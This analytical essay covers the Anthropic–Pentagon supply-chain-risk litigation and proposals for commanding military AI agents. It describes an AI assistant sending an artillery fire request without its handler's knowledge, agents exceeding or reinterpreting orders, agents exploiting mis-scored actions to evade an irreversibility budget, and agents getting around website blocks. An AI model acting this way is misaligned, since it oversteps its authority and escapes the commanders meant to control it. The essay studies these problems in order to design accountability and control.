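Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the government had used two legal powers against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no stated basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that her ruling is still in effect.

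The Washington case concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions but held that the law does not require Anthropic to have a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) gives the test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

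On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out.

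### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that a private company should not share in military command. Voters elect a president, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer for what they do under them. Anthropic is unelected, and if a company can rule out lawful missions, it has a share of command without any of that accountability. A general then has to consider the company's views when planning an operation.

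The built-in restrictions make this worse than an ordinary contract dispute because the model may stop working. If the Army drove trucks into a country that the sales contract ruled out, the seller could sue, but the trucks would still run. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary. He accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but those would not help a soldier whose software stopped working.

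O'Keefe and colleagues unexpectedly lend the Pentagon some support. They prefer that AI agents follow the law rather than their makers' values, because the law comes from a democratic process. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard seems to reflect the same preference. The disagreement is over who decides what is lawful. The Pentagon wants its own lawyers to decide, but a law-following agent might refuse an order they had approved. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether such a refusal would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

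### Anthropic's case

Anthropic can answer that declining to sell something is different from sabotaging it. The company stated its two limits openly, and the department was free to refuse them and buy elsewhere. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the 2018 law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. A hidden restriction would be dangerous in battle, but planners can work around one they know about.

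The company also has a good argument that it knows its model's weaknesses better than any general does. A maker that believes its product would choose the wrong people to kill should say so and decline to supply it for that purpose. CNAS agrees that AI is not always trustworthy. It blames slow purchasing and bureaucracy, rather than worries about ethics, for delays in military AI.

Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former national security officials, who served presidents of both parties, support the request. They told the court that the decision was made before the reasons for it, and that no company can promise to develop AI safely if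 any safeguard the department dislikes can get it blacklisted. A think tank close to Trump backed the Pentagon, pointing to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

The Pentagon has the stronger case that a private company should not direct lawful military operations from a distance, but Anthropic has the better argument about the remedy. Ending the contract would have protected the department from an unwelcome restriction in its own systems. Barring contractors from using Claude in any work for the department goes further and discourages other companies from disclosing weaknesses or insisting on limits.

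### NSPM-11's clause on vendors

Trump's June 2026 memorandum turned the department's position into a general policy. According to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the national security agencies rely on. Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

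The clause plainly covers a remote off switch and an update that the maker installs without permission. It is less clear whether it covers refusals that were already in the model when the Army bought it. The clause is about a capability that the company still *possesses*, and after delivery the maker has no more power over an old refusal than over any other behavior of the model. Such a refusal arguably does prevent use of the system for a particular purpose, but if the Army tested the model, found the refusal and accepted it, the better reading seems to be that the clause does not cover it.

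The clause makes military sense because an army can't fight with equipment that a supplier can turn off during a dispute, or that an enemy can turn off by breaking into the supplier's network. But the clause can also delay a safety fix. Suppose the maker learns from another customer that the river assistant's model sends fire requests without asking. The maker could otherwise disable that function in every patrol within the hour, but under the clause it has to warn the Army and wait for someone to act, perhaps over a weekend. A contract could reduce the delay by naming an officer who must decide within a fixed time on any safety warning from the maker.

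That officer would also make it clearer who is accountable. A maker that can no longer switch off or repair its product has a weaker duty to prevent the next accident, provided it gave the warning. The Army would then have sole control, and would bear most of the blame if it left a known fault in place.

### Refusals that the commander did not choose

The company commander is accountable for the patrol's assistant even if the maker decided a year earlier what it would refuse. Whether that is fair depends mostly on what the commander could have known. If the maker disclosed the refusals, the Army tested them, and the commander read the results, then the commander accepted them by fielding the assistant. If the maker did not disclose a refusal, the commander could not have accepted it, and the investigation should focus on the maker and the testers who missed it.

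So an army needs a list of what each model refuses and how often it wrongly refuses lawful orders in exercises. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would help a little. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would require weapon systems to record how they selected targets, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Wrong refusals would seem to belong in that repository, though it is uncertain whether these rules would cover an infantry assistant at all.

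Someone should also be accountable for removing a refusal. Suppose the assistant's model originally refused to request fire on people it had identified as civilians. It refused too often in exercises, so a procurement official had the maker remove the refusal. Later the sergeant orders the assistant to have the family shelled, and it passes the order on. The sergeant is guilty of a war crime whether or not the assistant refuses. But the official removed a check that might have prevented the shelling, and should have to show what evidence supported that choice and whether a narrower refusal would have worked.

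The Pentagon's victory in Washington adds to this burden. If the department alone decides which uses of a model are acceptable, it can hardly blame the vendor after a massacre for not blocking the order.

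## Proposals to command AI agents as subordinates

Some officers would let units retrain their own AI agents and remove the agents' refusals, because they think a commander should know and shape an agent as closely as a human subordinate. People in this debate disagree about how much authority a commander can sensibly give an agent that can't be blamed, and whether the commander can take all the blame instead. None of them suggests punishing the agents.

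### Commanding agents instead of using them

The most direct proposal comes from Major Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), Nichols objects to a Pentagon poster with the words "I want YOU to use AI", because "use" is a verb for tools. Nichols argues that armed forces should instead put agents under commanders, qualify them on tasks, tell them the commander's intent, trust them when they are cut off, and keep humans responsible for the risk.

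Part of the evidence comes from a hobby project that Nichols has run at home since 2023. Its agents, which now number in the dozens, search for underpriced AI hardware day and night, even when Nichols is unreachable. Nichols loses money if they fail, but concedes that nobody audits the project and that conditions at home differ from those on a battlefield.

The argument about qualification has better support. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who knew only the first result would not expect the second, so an agent has to qualify for each task separately, much as Army Cyber Command's agents already do.

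A unit can trust an agent that is cut off from communications only if the unit has the model with it. An agent that runs on a vendor's distant servers stops working when the connection fails, and both the unit and the vendor have authority over it. Nichols wants units to run smaller models on their own hardware, where commanders can inspect and retrain them. Where the enemy might capture the hardware, the unit should send a model whose loss it can accept.

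The part of Nichols's proposal that addresses accountability is owning the risk. When agents pass tasks down a chain to other agents, Nichols keeps the commander who fielded them answerable, even for tasks that no human wrote. The aim is "to make sure no human can hide behind what their agents did".

At the river, the company commander would answer for the fire request, as the Army's manual already implies. The proposal would also have forces keep a count of their agents and record whose authority each one works under and which missions it has qualified for. Forces would count the taskings that agents issued and no human wrote, such as the fire request. If the previous month's count had shown a dozen of these, the commander would have had reason to ask what they were.

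Nichols would start with about six officers, each commanding a unit of agents and ten humans for a year. Five of the ten would be noncommissioned officers, and the others would include a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber work and would not use force, so the river assistant, which is linked to the guns, would not qualify for the trial.

Nichols wants engineers to remove the refusals that vendors build into models and then train the models on the law of war. Officials from outside the unit would test the result before release. But if the commander later retrains the model, an internal certifying officer revalidates it. This is a weakness, because the officer has to pass or fail a superior's work. An outside tester would be slower but much more credible.

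Ten people could also be too few. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while keeping most of the people who coordinate that information and answer for it. In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system drew up plans in under a minute, and 97% were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable, although the vendor had cleaned up the data for the AI first. These results support having fewer people draft plans, but they don't justify cutting the people who can explain why the commander chose a particular plan.

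### Mine-detection dogs

Nichols expects some readers to insist that an agent is only a sophisticated tool, and responds by comparing agents to the US Army's mine-detection dogs. The Army calls the dogs a specialised detection tool, yet it assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness, so an army can evidently command something without first deciding what it is.

Comparing an AI agent to a mine-detection dog works well for blame. If a dog walks past a mine, nobody holds the dog responsible. An investigator would ask whether the dog and handler had trained on that kind of ground, whether the handler misread the dog, and who sent them. Those are sensible questions about an AI agent too.

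The comparison with dogs works badly for an agent that is cut off. A handler stays close to the dog and watches it, and the dog only gives a signal, which a person then acts on. A dog can't order engineers to open the road. The river assistant, however, wrote to the artillery in the patrol's name without the knowledge of its handler, the sergeant. The comparison therefore supports qualifying agents and holding their commanders responsible, but it offers little support for letting agents work out of sight.

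Unlike dogs, copies of one model also share the same faults. Suppose a commander has 50 agents and each has a 1% chance of exceeding its orders on a mission. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%, but there is almost no chance that ten do. If they all share one hidden flaw, all 50 exceed their orders on one mission in 100. The average number of failures is the same, but a commander can deal with one stray agent and probably not with 50. Nichols recognises this danger and replies that engineers who find a shared flaw can repair every copy, but this prevents a mass failure only if they find the flaw before it happens.

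Nichols also cites President Trump's June memorandum, which requires AI systems to "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that respect requires the choice to follow a rule or break it, and that only a subordinate has that choice. This argument relies heavily on the word "respect". Engineers commonly say that a program respects a user's permissions when they mean only that it stays within them.

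Calling an agent "equipment" or a "subordinate" may still affect how people behave. Officers who think of it as equipment may leave its faults to the maker, while those who think of it as a subordinate may start to excuse them. An army would do better to require qualification, written orders and a named commander for agents, as it does for people, and not let any commander use an agent's disobedience as an excuse.

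### Accountability in the unit's controls

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also want to bring agents under mission command, but they assign accountability differently. They are responding to the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an operator to understand a system, watch it and be able to stop it. They object that this needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and sacrifices the speed that armies want from autonomy.

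Proponents of commanding AI agents as subordinates would have commanders delegate authority by stating their intent and rely on the unit's controls, such as certification, training, limits in the orders and rules for reporting back. Accountability would then rest on these controls rather than on one operator's ability to intervene. Proponents also argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always precedes a system's deployment.

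In an invented example of how this would work, a soldier is badly wounded and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander sends the soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, chooses a partly covered route from the three it offers, and tells it to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must report this with a recommendation. It repeats the plan back and sets off.

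Dust on the track could give the vehicle away, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the route, and the only detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news and approves while the vehicle is still on the detour, and the soldier reaches surgery.

The vehicle exceeded a limit, but only after it had tried and failed to reach the commander, and a reasonable reading of the commander's intent allowed what it did. It therefore did not act beyond its orders in the sense used for the river patrol, whose assistant never tried to reach the sergeant. The US Army's manual calls for human subordinates to act as the vehicle did.

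The commander's approval is less convincing because it came while things were going well. If the detour had broken an axle and the soldier had died, the order and the vehicle's choice would have been the same, so the commander's accountability should be the same too. If commanders can decide afterwards whether to adopt what an agent did, they will be tempted to adopt only the successes. This commander could have settled the matter before departure by stating how far the vehicle was allowed to exceed the limit if it lost contact.

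Hepworth and colleagues rate machines against six principles of mission command. They think a machine can meet five of them, some only in a limited, functional sense. For a machine, for example, shared understanding means having a working model of the mission and its constraints. They answer "No" only for mutual trust, because a commander can have confidence in a supply vehicle, but the vehicle can't trust the commander. They also warn against reading feelings into machines. A vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant may look fond of the sergeant when a quirk in its training has biased it toward familiar data.

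Examining the whole unit helps explain what went wrong because it looks beyond the person nearest the machine, but it is a less reliable way to hold anyone accountable. After the Patriot shootings, investigators blamed rules, criteria and training, and apparently nobody lost their post. The river incident also crossed a boundary between units. The patrol had its limit and the battery presumably had its procedures, but no control covered communication between them, where a message from software was mistaken for one from the sergeant. Each control, and each link between two units, would need a named owner.

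### An agent that re-forms the intent

Both proposals assume that the agent's actions will reflect the commander's intent. Davidovic argues that a language-model agent replaces that intent with its own version. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might decide for itself what the order requires, setting sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, and reordering them when a new radar track appears.

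An AI agent's memory of earlier battles can also lead it to act differently in two situations that look identical to the commander, who can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake. Even a written rule about when to ask a human may depend on how the model interprets it.

At the river, the patrol's aim was to learn who used the crossing without being detected. An agent could turn "learn who" into "identify this vehicle", then "keep it in sight", then "stop it leaving". Each step is close to the one before, but stopping the vehicle would reveal the patrol.

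Human subordinates also re-form intent, and mission command depends on it. A lieutenant told to hold a bridge has to decide what holding it requires. Davidovic's argument is stronger as a claim about explanation. Human control should at least mean that human judgment is part of the ordinary explanation of why something happened. When the lieutenant acts, it is, because the lieutenant is human. But the assistant's sub-goals mostly explain why shells fell on that vehicle, while the company commander's approval of the link explains only why the request could reach the guns.

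Having a person approve the result does not fix this. Davidovic compares such a person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out a video that proved the alibi. The police officer's omission explains the mistake, not the prosecutor's signature. The battery officer was in the same position as the prosecutor.

The vehicle in the evacuation story repeated its plan back, which would catch a misreading at the start but not one that develops an hour later. An agent could report again whenever it changes its sub-goals, as long as it has a communications link. Davidovic also recommends safeguards that no language model interprets. A fixed rule that blocks fire requests, for example, applies regardless of how the agent interprets the commander's intent.

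The objection is a particular problem for the proposed trial units. Nichols would start with intelligence because it is further from the use of force, whereas Davidovic thinks intelligence analysis often determines which target a military strikes. The trial could avoid this problem by keeping the agents' findings out of targeting for the first year, but it would then show less about how the agents would perform in a war.

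### "Insubordination by algorithm"

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University warn that an AI system can exceed its commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or expected. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (2025), they call this "insubordination by algorithm". They think military operations need predictability, and that what a software company advertises as emergent intelligence is therefore a defect in a chain of command.

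A soldier who knowingly defies an order is insubordinate. An AI agent that recognises a limit and works around it does something similar, but one that misreads the order or receives false position data does not.

Unexpected behaviour can also be correct. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot describes supervising an autonomous aircraft and feeling the job change from pilot to "something like a dog handler". In one early flight, the agent had to stay inside an area on a map, and when it made an inappropriate turn, the pilot took over and gave it a planned heading. Taking over was right in a test, but in combat, a supervisor who stops every surprising action also stops the good ones. The pilot found no guidance on how to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

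Richard and colleagues find several proposed technical measures of whether an agent has drifted from its goal, but all are at an early stage and none is standard. If an agent at one headquarters reorders priorities, the units below receive new tasks, so they may mistake a misreading by the agent for an ordinary change of plan.

Annett and Giordano also argue that explaining a recommendation is not enough for accountability. A log may show which data counted most in the recommendation, but that doesn't justify acting on it. The river log might show that the vehicle's speed and direction raised its score. The families would want to know why anyone thought it acceptable to shell people on that basis, and only a person can answer that.

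*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes an alternative in which "the system performs; the human evaluates." Agents would have more freedom in gathering intelligence, but a human would have to approve the choice of a target and the attack on it. Annett and Giordano accept that these approvals take time. Designers, commanders and field supervisors would each remain responsible for their part.

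An agent that had lost contact could therefore keep watching but could not attack. This is safer than trusting the agent, but it may sometimes mean losing a battle. Human evaluation also requires independent information, which the battery officer did not have.

### Mission command with nobody to blame

Mission command may not require someone to punish. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name trust, understanding and intent as its key attributes. According to the US Army's *Understanding mission command*, the Prussians who developed it accepted that subordinates may err when they act aggressively. If an army punished every mistake, its officers would soon start waiting for orders.

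But the possibility of blame makes subordinates careful even where superiors rarely blame them. Technical limits can serve the same purpose for an AI agent, perhaps with better results, but only for dangers that somebody foresaw.

A commander can forgive a human subordinate's honest mistake without forgiving recklessness, by asking for the subordinate's reasons and judging whether they are sincere. An AI agent can also give reasons, but they are weak evidence of why it acted. A commander may therefore keep trusting a reckless agent because its explanation sounds like one a good lieutenant would give.

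When agents replace human subordinates, the largest loss is that nobody shares the commander's accountability. Ten lieutenants each answer for their own decisions, but a commander with 50 agents answers alone for what they decide, even when it may have been impossible to foresee. So it would be sensible to give an agent less authority than an equally capable lieutenant. But militaries have an incentive to give agents more authority, because agents are most useful where there are many of them and no human can reach them.

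Mission command can therefore work as a way of getting things done with agents, if limits on the agents replace much of the trust that commanders place in people. It works poorly as a way of dividing accountability. "Humans own the risk" could also be unfair to a careful officer who qualified the agents and set reasonable limits, but whose career ended because of a hidden flaw in the model. Good officers will refuse the job if superiors relieve everyone in that position, but owning the risk has no meaning if they relieve no one. Superiors could judge officers by what they delegated and on what evidence, but they would need a record of how much authority the agent had.

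### A budget for actions that nobody can undo

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes one way to put a number on delegated authority, called an irreversibility budget. Every action available to an agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for how far its consequences are beyond undoing. Looking something up in a database scores 0. Transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The software adds up the scores of everything the agent has done:

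S = s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₜ)

Here s(a) is the score of an action and t is the number of actions so far. The commander sets a budget, B. Once S reaches or passes B, the agent must stop and ask a human for new authority. It must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so the commander can step in earlier.

Limiting the sum catches cumulative effects that a limit on single actions misses. For example, an agent might take 50 small steps, each within its authority, that together commit a force to a course it can't reverse. At 0.1 each, those steps would use up a budget of 5.0.

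A group of agents also has a shared budget. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Each has a budget of 5.0, for a total of 40, but the group's cap is 25. If all eight use their budgets at the same rate, the group has to stop when each has used 3.125. If five drones use their full 5.0, they leave nothing for the other three.

The drones have to communicate to know the group's total. If the enemy jams them, each knows only how much it has used, and together they could go well past 25. A commander who expects jamming could instead give each drone a fixed limit of 3.125. The group cap would then hold without communication, but a drone with little to do could not pass its share to a busy one.

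If a weapon release authorisation scores only 1, an agent with a budget of 5.0 could send five of them before it had to stop. The surveillance drones in the example presumably carry no weapons, but the scale is meant to work for other agents too. Some actions should need a person's approval every time, however much of the budget is left.

It also matters whether the software checks the budget before or after an action. Suppose the river assistant has a budget of 1.0. Launching the drone uses 0.1, flying it over the river uses 0.3, and requesting fire uses 1. After the flight the total is 0.4, which is under the limit, so the assistant may still act. It sends the fire request, which raises the total to 1.4, and has to stop only when the shells are already on their way. Software that added each action's amount to the total before allowing it would have blocked the request. The numbers are invented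 to illustrate the actual rule.

Stopping can also be dangerous. If the evacuation vehicle used up its budget in the dead zone, it would wait while the soldier bled, unable to request more authority. The commander would have to specify in advance what the vehicle should do. It should probably keep going, whereas a reconnaissance drone may need to fly home.

### Who sets the scores

In Sahoo's proposal, the commander sets the size of the budget, but others decide what a unit of it represents. Developers classify the actions and build the accounting into the software. Procurement agencies verify that the classifications are accurate and that the agent can't bypass the limit, and national regulators set minimum standards for how actions are classified. After a serious incident, a review traces the causes and can hold any of these parties accountable, including the commander.

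Developers could easily get the scores wrong. One might give a fire request 0.1, reasoning that it is only a message and that a human officer decides whether to fire. Another might give it 1, because the officer usually approves and a shell can't be recalled once fired. The first developer's table would have let the assistant send several requests within the budget of 1.0, and the company commander would have seen a low total and thought the patrol was safe.

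Giving each action a single score also ignores the circumstances. Flying a drone over an empty field is nearly harmless, but flying it over an enemy post may reveal the patrol, and that can't be undone. Sahoo wants the classification to consider how many people or things an action affects and how urgently someone would have to reverse it, and both depend on where the agent is. A table covering every situation would be too long for anyone to check.

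Mistakes in the table of scores do more harm when the agent is misaligned. If a developer scores 200 actions and gets five wrong, an agent that ignores the scores will seldom use those five, but an agent trying to finish its task within the budget has a reason to prefer any action whose score is too low. OpenAI's agents found ways around blocks on websites, and most of those would be harder than using an action with too low a score.

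If a score is wrong, the developer who set it and the procurement official who accepted it should be the first to answer for it. The commander's responsibility depends on what the table showed. A commander who could see that a fire request carried a penalty of 0.1 and said nothing also made a mistake. A commander who saw only a total had much less chance to notice the error, though superiors could still ask why the commander relied on a number without knowing what it measured.

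The table may also change the maker's liability. A trained model rarely has specifications precise enough for the government contractor defence, but a table of scores might supply them. If the Army approved a score of 0.1 for a fire request and the software applied exactly that score, the maker could argue that officials chose that limit. Whoever signs the table for the Army may therefore take over part of the maker's liability, and should have the time and test results to check each line.
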